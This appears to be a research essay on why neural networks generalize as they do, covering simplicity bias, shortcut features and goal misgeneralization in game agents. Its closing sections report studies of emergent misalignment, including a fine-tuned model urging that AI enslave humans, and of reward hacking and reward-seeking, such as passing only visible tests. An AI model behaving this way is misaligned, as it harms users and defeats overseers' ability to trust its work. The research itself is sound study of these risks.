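Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes how volume affects a Bayesian learner as the number of examples grows. Let V(c) be the volume of the region around a solution where the loss is within c of its minimum. As c approaches zero, V(c) shrinks in proportion to c^λ, where the exponent λ is called the local learning coefficient. If a model has one weight w and its loss is w², the region has a width of 2√c and λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the width is 2c^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. For c = 0.0001, the widths are 0.02 and 0.2, so the weight can move ten times as far from the solution with the lower λ before the loss exceeds c.

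When the loss curves upwards like w² in every direction, λ is half the number of weights. In neural networks it can be much lower, because many changes to the weights have little or no effect. The post *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* concludes that "overparameterized" models are not really overparameterized, and that broad basins only partly explain generalization.

A Bayesian learner with n examples weights each setting by e^(−n × average loss). Only settings within about 1/n of the minimum loss L contribute much, and their volume is proportional to n^(−λ). The whole region therefore has a weight of about e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this weight is the free energy, which is approximately

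free energy = nL + λ log n,

leaving out terms that grow more slowly. The region with the lowest free energy is the most probable.

Suppose two solutions fit equally well, but the first has λ = 100 and the second has λ = 101. With 10,000 examples, their free energies differ by log 10,000, or about 9.2, which makes the first solution 10,000 times as probable as the second. With a million examples, it is a million times as probable. A small advantage in fit can outweigh this difference. At 10,000 examples, the second solution would be more probable if its average loss were lower by more than about 0.0009.

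The odds change because they are between regions of weights, and each region includes many settings that fit slightly less well than its best one. More data rule out these settings, and the region with the higher λ loses a larger share of its volume. Data couldn't change the odds between two individual hypotheses that gave every example the same probability. If a proxy goal and the intended goal had different values of λ, more training data of the same kind would favour the one with the lower value. We can't tell from the formula which goal that would be.

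It also describes a Bayesian learner, but SGD spreads its solutions differently. Scherlis and Belrose explain this with a bowl-shaped loss that is 100 times as steeply curved in one direction as in another. For a Bayesian learner with plenty of data, the spread of probable weights in the steep direction is always a tenth of the spread in the shallow one. Gradient descent from random starting weights shrinks the two spreads at different exponential rates. When the learning rate times the number of steps reaches 0.05, the steep spread is about 1/141 of the shallow one, and at 0.1 it is about 1/20,000. Adding equal noise in every direction would eventually produce the Bayesian spread, but in deep networks this would take unrealistically long. The noise in SGD is also not equal, because it is stronger in steep directions.

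Scherlis and Belrose therefore think the strict claim, that training draws samples from the Bayesian posterior, is probably false for real networks. They find it reasonable to make the weaker claim that volume determines how often training ends in each basin, but not where it ends within a basin.

### What the optimizer and the starting weights change

The 13 optimizers that Huang and colleagues tried reach similar accuracy on ordinary test images, but they can differ on other tests. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on three versions of MNIST in turn, each with its pixels scrambled differently. Networks trained with Shampoo, an optimizer that accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradients of others, retained more accuracy on the earlier versions than networks trained with SGD or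 AdamW, a variant of Adam. When the networks instead learned the digits two at a time, accuracy on earlier pairs fell much more sharply with Adam than with Shampoo, and lowering Adam's learning rate didn't help.

Pascanu and colleagues think Shampoo makes fewer wasteful changes to the weights and so stores each task in a smaller part of the network. They describe these examples as closer to thought experiments than a new method. They also point out that the usual explanation of double descent depends on the optimizer. Larger networks may have more exact fits near the starting weights, but this helps only an optimizer that moves in small steps and ends up nearby.

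The volume hypothesis allows for some effect of the optimizer. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that networks trained with Adam often predict slightly worse than those trained with SGD because Adam partly corrects for the uneven map from weights to functions. This correction would speed up training but reduce the advantage that simple functions get from their larger volume.

Starting weights can matter even more. In linear regression, they partly determine which exact fit gradient descent finds. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) tested for a similar effect in ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 by varying the overall size of the random starting weights. With SGD at a low learning rate and a batch size of 128, a nine-layer network fitted at least 99.5 per cent of its training images at every starting size, but its test accuracy ranged from 85.0 per cent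 with the smallest starting weights to 58.6 per cent with the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 left the difference almost unchanged.

With Adam, the difference was only 4.3 points. It disappeared with well-tuned SGD, which used a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images, and reached 94.2 per cent accuracy from every starting size. Das and colleagues conclude that regularization, explicit or implicit, removes the influence of a network's starting weights, and that training time alone is a poor measure of how much of that influence is gone. For plain SGD, they estimate the effect by adding up the squared learning rate over all steps and dividing by the batch size. By this measure, one step at ten times the learning rate has the same effect as 100 ordinary steps. With a batch size of 16, raising the learning rate tenfold cut the difference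 in test accuracy from 22.8 to 9.7 points, but with a batch size of 128 it reduced the difference very little.

These results limit what we can infer about trained networks from random ones. The architecture's bias toward simple functions may survive training, but how much survives depends on the whole training procedure. Size is also only one feature of the starting weights. Das and colleagues didn't test whether networks forget what they learned in earlier training, which matters more for a pretrained language model.

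### Grokking and what training learns first

Training may end with a different solution from the one it finds first. In grokking, a network fits its training data almost perfectly but does no better than chance on test data for a long time, and then learns the general rule. The standard example is a small transformer that learns division modulo 97, arithmetic in which the numbers wrap around after 96, from a portion of the possible problems.

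Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, explain both phenomena with patterns that a network learns at different speeds. In their model, the probability that a pattern gives the right answer for a training example at time t is

p(t) = γ / (1 + e^(−α(t − b))),

where γ is the highest probability the pattern can reach, α is its learning speed and b is the time at which it is halfway there. A quick heuristic comes first and works on new cases. Memorization comes next and doesn't. A slower pattern that generalizes well comes last, and the network uses it in preference to the others once it has learned it. Test accuracy therefore rises, falls and rises again. By changing only the highest probabilities of the heuristic and the slow pattern, Davies and colleagues could turn a curve that looks like grokking into one that looks like double descent.

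In the division task, the heuristic is that zero divided by anything is zero. This produces a small early rise in test accuracy, as the model predicts. Davies and colleagues also predicted that grokking would occur with increasing model size, and it did. But they put the final preference for the general pattern into the model by hand, so it doesn't explain where that preference comes from. Weight decay makes grokking happen sooner, and they speculate that it does so by hindering memorization.

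An inductive bias can thus affect both how quickly training learns a solution and whether training keeps it. A developer who stops as soon as the training results look perfect may get the memorized solution, even if longer training would have replaced it. Stopping early could likewise leave a system with a proxy goal if training learned the proxy quickly and the intended goal slowly. Training could also learn the intended goal first and later replace it with a proxy, because in the model of Davies and colleagues, the pattern that training finally prefers need not be the one that people want.

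Measurements of volume during grokking seem to conflict. Fan and colleagues found that the network moves steadily from a large basin to a smaller one that contains the general rule. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* instead reports that generalizing solutions have a particularly large advantage in volume, and that ordinary optimizers get trapped in memorizing solutions because they reduce the loss too quickly, much as rapid cooling traps a liquid as glass. Both findings can be true if the general rule has many small basins with a large combined volume. The second paper also describes an experimental optimizer that avoids grokking and finds generalizing solutions with large weights, so small weights are not necessary for learning the rule.

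Networks that have learned the same general rule can still differ in how well they retain it. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared networks trained with AdamW with networks sampled from the larger-volume solutions, again in modular arithmetic. After both had memorized some new, noisy data, the sampled networks still had a test accuracy of about 95 per cent on the original task, while the AdamW networks fell to about 75 per cent. The sampled networks' weight matrices used more independent directions than the AdamW networks' did. Pascanu and colleagues had instead linked better memory to representations that use fewer directions, though they measured the activity inside the network rather than its weights.

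## Which kind of simplicity networks prefer and when it selects a shortcut

Neural networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions, and some of this bias seems to remain after training. But "simple" has at least five meanings in the literature on neural networks, and a function can be simple in one sense and complex in another.

| Sense of "simple" | What it measures | Simple in this sense, complex in another |
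|---|---|---|
| Low norm | Sum of the squared weights | A network with small random weights has a long description |
| Smoothness, or low frequency | How quickly the output changes with the input | A gentle curve through random heights has a long description |
| Short description | Bits needed to specify the function | A tall square wave is not smooth |
| Few input features | How many inputs affect the answer | A square wave in a single input is not smooth |
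| Low running cost | Steps needed to compute an answer | A stored list of answers has a long description |

One function can be much simpler than another in smoothness but much more complex in description length. A square wave that jumps between 0 and 1,000 at every whole number can be described in one line of code, but it is far from smooth. A second function joins 1,000 points with straight lines. The points are spaced one unit apart, and each has a random height chosen from 1,024 possible values between 0 and 1. This function is never steeper than 1, but describing it takes 10 bits per point, or 10,000 bits in all.

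The norm differs from the other measures because it is a property of the weights, and many settings of the weights can give the same function. For example, multiplying a number by 1 twice leaves it unchanged, and so does multiplying it by 10 and then by 0.1. The squared weights add up to 2 in the first case and 100.01 in the second.

The program with the shortest description is often not the one that needs the least computation. A program that searches for a way through any maze can be short but slow, while a list of the turns in one maze is long but quick to follow. A simple feedforward network does the same amount of arithmetic for every input, so its size limits how much computation the functions it can compute may require. Within that limit, minimizing training error does not favor functions that need less computation.

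### Maxwell's objection

John Maxwell gave the example of the tall square wave in the comments on Hubinger's 2019 post. The argument that training favours learned optimizers is about description length, and Maxwell knew of no argument that smoother functions have shorter descriptions. Weight decay makes a model smoother without shortening its description, while rounding the weights to fewer bits shortens the description without making the model smoother. If SGD favours smooth functions, it is unclear why it should find learned optimizers.

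Maxwell argued that even if smooth functions are usually compressible, a model that learns one may not represent it in compressed form. A short search procedure might reproduce the model's behaviour even though the model contains no such procedure. We would then have no reason to expect the model to search in a very unfamiliar situation. Maxwell still expected description length to matter in the long run, because a highly capable system would probably need to remove redundancy from its thinking.

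### Low frequencies first

The most direct evidence comes from networks trained to reproduce sums of sine waves. Such sums can reproduce almost any curve, with slow waves for the broad shape and fast ones for the details. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), Rahaman and co-workers found that networks learned the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as tall as the slowest. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) calculates that, for functions of one input, learning time grows with the square of the frequency, so a wave that is ten times as fast takes about 100 times as long to learn. If slow waves are enough to fit the data, the network will never learn the fast ones. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) explains that this acts much like a penalty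 on roughness.

Low-frequency functions aren't always easy to learn, however. The 2019 analysis also found that two-layer networks without bias terms (the constants normally added to each unit's input) cannot even represent some low-frequency functions.

*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) found a bias towards low frequencies in modern image classifiers too. But changes that improved test accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall and lower frequencies near the examples of each class. A good classifier may need to be smooth around the data and change sharply elsewhere, so a single measure of its overall smoothness is a poor guide to how well it predicts.

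### Simplicity before training

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the preference exists before training. They gave small networks random weights, computed the output at every point of a grid, and treated the outputs as a picture. They measured the picture's complexity in three ways: its average frequency, the average order of the polynomials needed to reproduce it, and how well a standard method that looks for repeated patterns could compress it. The three measures agreed closely.

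The results depended heavily on the activation function, the rule that each unit applies to the sum of its inputs. With the popular ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, almost every random network computed a simple function, regardless of its depth or the size of its weights. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activations, complexity rose sharply as the networks became deeper or their weights larger. Layer normalization and residual connections, two standard components of modern networks, made the functions simpler. Multiplying internal signals by each other, as attention layers do, made the functions more complex.

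Width had no effect, so if wider networks end up with simpler functions, as Hubinger's argument suggests, training must be the cause. This fits Peleg and Hein's finding that the benefit of width comes from the optimizer.

These preferences also affected how networks performed after training. In one task, networks had to decide whether the sum of a list of whole numbers, divided by M, left a remainder of at most M/2. ReLU networks learned the rule for M = 10. For M = 7 and M = 4, where the answer changes more often as the sum grows, they could fit the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions after Teney and colleagues tuned the scale of their internal signals.

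The two kinds of simplicity, frequency and compressibility, agree closely in the functions that small random networks compute, which partly answers Maxwell. But a method that looks for repeated patterns would miss a short search program that produces complicated output, so the agreement is weak evidence about learned optimizers.

Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, tried to replicate these findings using the local volume that Scherlis and Belrose had introduced. If complex functions take up less of parameter space, random networks with larger weights or more layers should have smaller local volumes. The researchers did not find this in 100 random networks of each kind. Volume was also a poor predictor of learning. ReLU networks had similar volumes to networks with GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, but more of the GELU networks grokked modular addition. These results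 cast doubt on the assumption that simple functions have large volumes, but they don't refute the original measurements, because local volume is a different quantity from frequency or compressibility. The researchers think a single measure of complexity is unlikely to capture a network's inductive bias.

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) studied description length in language models. They designed small languages for generating number sequences so that they could find the shortest expression for each sequence. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, gave exponentially higher probability to sequences with short expressions, and its larger versions had a stronger preference for them. Language models with random weights had the same kind of preference.

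This preference suits real data, which are usually highly compressible, unlike most possible data. Fewer than one in 500,000 random bit strings has a description even 20 bits shorter than itself. But Goldblum and colleagues measured the complexity of the sequences, while the argument for learned optimizers concerns the procedure the model uses internally to produce them.

### Tasks that need more complexity

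In a later paper, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for the best activation function for each of more than 20 datasets. They alternated between training a network with the activation function fixed and adjusting the function's shape to improve accuracy on held-out data. For image classification, the search barely improved on ReLU, and when it started from ReLU it produced a function very similar to GELU, which is already in wide use.

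A weaker preference for simplicity helped on other tasks. When the networks had to output a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, irregular activation functions did better, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. On 16 tabular datasets, where a small change in an input such as the day of the week can change the answer abruptly, learned activation functions closed the gap between neural networks and decision trees. On modular addition, they almost eliminated the delay in grokking, and the networks learned the rule about ten times faster than with ReLU. A single activation function learned on 22 such algorithmic tasks averaged 61.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 19.9 per cent for ReLU.

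These networks were small, but Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, studied CLIP, a family of larger models that match images with text. They measured how strongly a model responds to an image's coarse features compared with its fine ones, and used a smoother activation function to strengthen the preference for coarse features. In one model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy on a newer test set from 90.2 to 92.3 per cent. But accuracy under a common adversarial attack, which makes tiny changes to an image to cause a mistake, fell from 41.2 to 26.6 per cent. Less smoothing worked best for photographs from wildlife cameras, which contain more fine detail.

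### Networks that use only the simplest feature

When several features predict the label, a preference for simplicity can lead a network to use only one of them. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which they knew how simple each feature was. They measured simplicity by counting the straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate two classes using that feature alone. The boundary needs one piece if the classes lie on either side of a single point, and four if they alternate in five bands.

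The researchers tested which features a trained network used by shuffling a feature's values between examples, so that the feature no longer predicted the label. One dataset had one single-cut feature and 249 five-band features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. Shuffling the single-cut feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, but shuffling the other 249 together did not lower it.

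They found the same with images. Each image had a handwritten digit at the top and a CIFAR-10 photograph at the bottom, with zeros always above cars and ones always above trucks. Four standard image classifiers reached 100 per cent accuracy by relying only on the digits, and shuffling the photographs made no difference. The photographs were also informative, since one of these networks reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on them alone.

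The preference persisted when the simple feature was less accurate. In another dataset, the single-cut feature was right 95 per cent of the time, while several seven-band features were always right. Networks trained on all the features relied on the single-cut one and reached about 95 per cent accuracy on new examples. The same networks reached 100 per cent when the researchers removed the single-cut feature. With it present, training accuracy was still above 98 per cent, so the networks must have memorized most of the examples that feature got wrong. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not solve the problem. On these datasets, neither did averaging several networks or training on adversarial examples.

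Harshay Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. Gradient descent learns to rely on the single-cut feature even when a more complex feature separates the classes by a wider gap and would therefore be harder to disrupt with small input changes. They suggested that the same bias might explain both poor performance after a distribution shift and vulnerability to adversarial attacks. Chang and colleagues' results complicate this, because a stronger preference for coarse features improved performance after a distribution shift but increased vulnerability to adversarial attacks.

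*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) noted that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial images because researchers had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. It supplied a definition for networks with one hidden layer and established that they have the bias. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (Bell and Sagun, 2022) found that the bias can do harm even without an obvious shortcut. If one group's examples are more complex for a model than another's, the gap in accuracy between the groups can widen even when both are equally common in the training data.

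Which feature a network relies on also depends on its architecture. Teney and colleagues trained networks on similar combinations of digits and photographs, but with ten classes. A ReLU network used only the digits, and its accuracy was no better than chance when only the photographs were informative. An activation function optimized for the photographs made the network rely on them more, but after enough further training the network again relied mainly on the digits.

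### Larger models and minority groups

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) tested whether larger models rely more on shortcuts. It used two image datasets in which an irrelevant attribute usually agrees with the label. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. The researchers gave rare combinations of label and attribute extra weight in training, so that every combination counted equally, and measured the error on the combination where the model did worst.

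Larger models had lower average error but higher error on the worst group. On CelebA, worst-group error rose from 25.6 per cent for the smallest network to more than 60 per cent for networks large enough to fit the training data exactly. On Waterbirds, it was 26.6 per cent for the best small model and at least 42.4 per cent for every model that fitted the training data exactly. The large models had learned the rare training examples perfectly, but this didn't carry over to new ones.

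The researchers' artificial dataset helps explain why. It has 3,000 examples, each with 100 very noisy measurements of the true label and 100 much cleaner measurements of a spurious attribute, which agrees with the label 90 per cent of the time. Averaging an example's label measurements gives the wrong answer for about 16 per cent of the examples, so a model that relies on them has to memorize about 480 exceptions to fit the data exactly. A model that relies on the spurious attribute has to memorize only the 300 examples where the attribute and the label disagree.

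Memorizing an example requires extra weight in a direction of its own, as the spiky part of a benign overfit does. The minimum-norm solution therefore tends to memorize as few examples as possible, which here means using the shortcut. Very large models had a worst-group error of about 55 per cent on this dataset, compared with 28.5 per cent for the best small one. When the attribute agreed with the label only half the time, so that the shortcut would have left 1,500 exceptions, Sagawa and colleagues found that large models did better than small ones even on the worst group.

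Giving rare examples extra weight doesn't help a model that fits its training data exactly, because in the linear case training approaches the same solution with or without the extra weight. Discarding most of the common examples works better, because a model that uses the correct feature then has fewer exceptions to memorize. On CelebA, keeping equal numbers from each group left only 3.4 per cent of the training data. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1 per cent, and its average error of 11.1 per cent was about the same as that of the best small network trained on all the data.

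Without the extra weight on rare groups, worst-group error was high at every model size, so these results don't mean that small models avoid shortcuts by themselves. Larger models can also be more robust to some other kinds of distribution shift.

Ordinary testing may not reveal that a model relies on a shortcut. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that avoiding a spurious feature can trade off against achieving a low test loss on data from the training distribution. A developer who picks the model with the lowest test loss may therefore pick one that relies on the spurious feature.

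### Exact fits that cannot avoid the shortcut

A better training method might find an exact fit that uses the right feature. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, proved that for linear classifiers this is sometimes impossible. In their model, the data come from different environments, such as hospitals. The input for an example with label y, which is 1 or −1, is

x = y × (core feature) + θ × y × (spurious feature) + noise,

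where θ is a number between −1 and 1 that differs between environments. Suppose a classifier responds to the core feature with strength c and to the spurious one with strength s. Its average score in favour of the right answer is c + θs. If s is at least as large as c, this score is zero or negative in some environment, and the classifier is wrong there at least half the time.

The learner receives examples from two environments and knows which example came from which. Wald and colleagues showed that, for suitable strengths of the two features and enough input dimensions, any method that fits the training data with some margin will fail in this way with at least 99 per cent probability. An exact fit that uses only the core feature exists, but the data don't contain enough information to distinguish it from the other exact fits.

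A method that doesn't fit the data exactly can succeed in the same setting. Suppose θ is 1 in one environment and 0.5 in the other. Averaging the examples in each environment, after multiplying each input by its label, gives roughly

- core + spurious in the first,
- core + 0.5 × spurious in the second.

Subtracting half the first average from the second leaves half the core feature and none of the spurious one. Wald and colleagues' method finds this combination by requiring the average score on held-out positive examples to be the same in both environments. But the combination gives negative weight to the first environment's examples, so the classifier can't fit them all.

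They also tested a similar two-stage method on Waterbirds, using features from a pretrained network. A standard penalty for treating the two backgrounds differently worked only up to about 1,000 features, where the classifier began to fit its training data exactly. The two-stage method reduced the difference in missed detections between the backgrounds by an average of 20 per cent, whatever the number of features.

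The theorem covers only linear classifiers in certain settings, though Wald and colleagues expect it to extend further. It has little direct bearing on language model pretraining, where there is usually far too much data to fit exactly, but fine-tuning on a small dataset is closer to the case it describes. The two-stage method also needs environments where θ differs for the spurious feature. In CoinRun, the coin was by the wall on every training level, so the method would have no such difference to use.

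### How the amount of data changes the choice

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the choice between features by comparing description lengths. They suppose that a network behaves like a learner that minimizes

bits to describe the rule + N × (extra bits per label),

where N is the number of training examples and the extra bits measure how much worse the rule predicts than the best possible one. The table compares three rules for classifying a coloured digit with a small watermark, using invented costs.

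| Rule | Bits to describe it | Extra bits per label | Total for 1,000 examples | Total for 10,000 | Total for 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, a simple shortcut | 100 | 0.5 | 600 | 5,100 | 500,100 |
| Shape, the intended feature | 1,100 | 0.1 | 1,200 | 2,100 | 101,100 |
| Shape plus watermarks that reveal the environment | 11,100 | 0 | 11,100 | 11,100 | 11,100 |

The shortcut is best up to 2,500 examples, and the intended feature is best from 2,500 to 100,000. Beyond 100,000, the learner exploits the watermarks, which would mislead it in a new environment. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the shortcut when data are scarce, but protects against reliance on the watermarks when there is a moderate amount of data.

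Marty and colleagues tested the two switches separately, with networks that had to tell whether a digit was smaller or greater than 5. They estimated a rule's description length from how much data a network needed to learn it, so "simple" here means learnable from little data. The dataset sizes at which the networks switched features closely matched the predictions, with a correlation of 0.976, although the networks switched gradually. The features in this test were cleanly separable, but features in real data often aren't. Marty and colleagues also suggest that pretraining can make a complex feature easier to learn by teaching a network much of it in advance.

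Both switches occur because one rule predicts the training labels better than the other. If the two rules predict them equally well, as in CoinRun, the learner keeps the one with the shorter description, no matter how large N is.

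## When a trained system learns the wrong goal

Training can move a learner from a shortcut to the intended feature only if the data include cases where the two give different answers. When such cases are rare, a system with the wrong goal can pass almost any test built from the same kind of data.

### Why low test error does not settle the goal

Suppose the intended goal and a proxy goal call for different actions in a fraction p of cases, and for the same action in all the others. Two equally competent systems, one with each goal, then behave differently only in that fraction, so

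error of the system with the proxy goal ≤ error of the system with the intended goal + p.

If a proxy conflicts with the intended goal in a fraction p of cases, a guarantee with a margin wider than p can't distinguish a system that pursues the proxy from one that pursues the intended goal. The classical bound for a million models and 10,000 examples has a margin of about 3 per cent, so a system could satisfy it while pursuing a proxy that conflicts with the intended goal in 1 per cent of cases.

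Direct testing can also miss rare conflicts. If conflicts occur in 1 in 10,000 episodes, a random sample of 10,000 episodes has about a 37 per cent chance of containing none, or (1 − 0.0001)^10,000. Developers would need about 30,000 episodes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. If the system then ran for ten million episodes, it would encounter about 1,000 conflicts. An error rate also gives a disastrous mistake the same weight as a trivial one.

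When p is 0, as on the original CoinRun levels, no test on that distribution can distinguish the systems. Double descent doesn't help, because the second descent only lowers error on the same distribution. To find out which goal a model has, researchers have to create situations where the goals conflict or examine the model's internal workings.

### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues also trained CoinRun agents with the coin in a random place in some levels, instead of at the right-hand end. Moving the coin in just 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and moving it in more levels reduced it further.

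The goals conflicted in even fewer levels than that, because an agent that ignores the coin often runs into it anyway. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, repeated the original experiment with 100,000 training levels. Its standard agent got a randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, and a baseline agent did so in 55.50 per cent, so the standard agent probably picked up most of its coins in passing. At either rate, if 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, an agent that ignored the coin would lose less than 1 per cent of its training reward. This small loss was apparently enough to change which goal most agents learned.

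*Goal Misgeneralization* reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later found it wherever it was, so the training levels don't have to cover every position. The agents could have earned full reward in training by searching only the last fifth. Once running to the end no longer worked perfectly, the inductive bias therefore favoured the intended goal over at least this more complicated proxy.

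Langosco and colleagues also tested agents in other games, where the proxy took different forms.

| Game | Situation in training | Situation in the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | The cheese is always in the top right corner | The cheese is in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | The target is a yellow diagonal line | The maze contains a red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89 per cent of the time |
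| Keys and chests | There are twice as many chests as keys, and only opening chests earns reward | There are twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

The agent in the second maze relied on colour rather than shape, much as image classifiers rely on the simpler of two features. Whether this was a mistake depends on what the designers wanted, because colour and shape both identified the target in every training maze. In the game with keys and chests, the agent could get keys more often than open chests. Langosco and colleagues think this may be why it learned to value keys, since a goal reached more often is easier to learn.

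Varying the reward's position during training worked less well in the cheese maze than in CoinRun. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. Training can therefore leave a proxy in place even when the proxy no longer matches the reward exactly. The share of conflicting cases needed to remove a proxy evidently depends on the task and how strongly the inductive bias favours that proxy.

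### Two proxies in one agent

The CoinRun agent had two parts that learned from the same levels. The actor chose actions, and the critic estimated how much reward would follow from each situation. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave much higher estimates near the end of a level, whether or not a coin was there, which suggests that it had learned to associate reward with the wall there.

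They then made the wall permeable. An actor that shared the critic's preference would have stopped at the wall, but in all 114 cases where the actor reached the wall, it passed through and continued to the right. The actor and the critic had learned different proxies, both of which worked perfectly in training. Langosco and colleagues attribute this to a difference in the two parts' inductive biases.

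Claiming that an agent has a goal requires more evidence than a low score. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's behaviour in the new situation. Either it is pursuing some reward, possibly the wrong one, or it is a "device" that follows a fixed rule without a goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the score is low and the behaviour is more probable under the first explanation than the second.

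They tried this definition in a small grid where the agent had to reach a particular square. The calculated probability that an agent was pursuing a goal was 0.9999 if it reliably went to the square where the target used to be, but only about 0.07 if it had memorized a route and moved at random elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments, and reasonable prior probabilities for the possible goals are hard to choose.

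Langosco and colleagues also say that their experiments do not show that the agents were learned optimizers. An agent can competently run past a coin without searching through plans, and none of these agents had a reason to hide anything from its developers.

### Emergent misalignment in language models

A game-playing agent starts training with no knowledge, so it learns its proxies from the game. A pretrained language model already represents many kinds of character and behaviour, and fine-tuning can strengthen one of these even when the examples only weakly suggest it.

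Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but in conversations unrelated to programming it also produced malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of open-ended questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned in this way, compared with none of the original model's.

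The examples were compatible with at least two generalizations, a narrow one (write insecure code) and a broad one (behave harmfully). Training produced a good deal of the broad one. When Betley and colleagues changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security, training no longer caused broad misalignment. The code was identical in the two datasets, so the model's generalization must have depended on what the code implied about the assistant.

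*Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) examines why training usually reaches the broad solution. The researchers used bad medical advice instead of insecure code, and ordinary fine-tuning on it made models broadly misaligned. To get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to add a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. Training can therefore reach the narrow solution, but without the penalty it usually reaches the broad one.

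They compared the two solutions using measures similar to those in generalization theory. The broad solution was more efficient, meaning it reached a lower training loss for a given parameter norm. It was also more stable, since random changes to the learned weights raised its loss by less. A preference for either small norms or wide basins would therefore favour the broad solution.

A small linear example shows how a preference for low norm can spread a change in values. Suppose fine-tuning has to shift a model's answers to medical questions by 1 unit. It can change a weight u, which affects all answers with strength 2, or a weight v, which affects only medical answers with strength 1. The training examples then require

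2u + v = 1.

The narrow solution is u = 0 and v = 1, with a squared norm of 1. The minimum-norm solution is u = 0.4 and v = 0.2, with a squared norm of 0.2. Gradient descent would find the minimum-norm solution if both weights started at zero, but that solution also shifts the answers to all other questions by 0.8. If those answers had to stay the same, u would have to be 0, and only the narrow solution would remain. The added penalty roughly imposes this requirement.

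The result depends on the strengths. If u had a strength of 0.1 instead of 2, the minimum-norm solution would shift the other answers by only about 0.01. Pretraining determines most of these strengths in a real model, so we can't use low norm alone to predict how far a change will spread. The bias toward low norm applies whether or not the change is good, so if the model also has an efficient broad direction for honest or careful behaviour, good examples in one area could improve its behaviour elsewhere.

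This is the closest link so far between the norms that explain double descent and the values of a language model. But it concerns whether fine-tuning changes a model narrowly or broadly, and with either change the model gives the bad medical advice in the examples. It doesn't imply that training on good examples would produce harmful goals.

### Measuring whether a model seeks reward

During reinforcement learning, a program or another model, called the grader, scores the trained model's attempts at tasks. The trained model might learn to do the tasks as its developers intend, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour.

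Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking, which means earning a high score through actions the designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that could cheat on a programming task by writing code that passes only the visible tests. If the model decides against this because a grader would probably notice, it is seeking reward but not hacking it. A simple game-playing agent can hack its reward without having any concept of a grader.

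Whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking model and one with the intended goal act alike. Højmark and colleagues distinguished them by changing what a model believed about the grader's preference. They couldn't just state the preference in a prompt, because capable models may treat such a statement as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, noticed the conflict between grader and user in one such prompt and submitted the code the user wanted.

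They instead fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and training manuals, that presented the grader's preferences as fact. The documents described what the grader rewarded but not how AI models responded to it, so that the trained model would have no behaviour to imitate. In most tests, the preference was about a harmless point of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks.

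An early version of the method failed. Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which European law favoured a certain style. The model concluded that the leadership would want to follow European law, and adopted the style. A change in behaviour after a model learns what one authority prefers therefore doesn't reveal whom the model is trying to please.

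The final method sets two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers style A and users prefer style B, and another copy learns the reverse. If R₁ is the share of answers in style A from the first copy and R₂ is the share from the second, the measure is

gap = ln[R₁ / (1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂ / (1 − R₂)].

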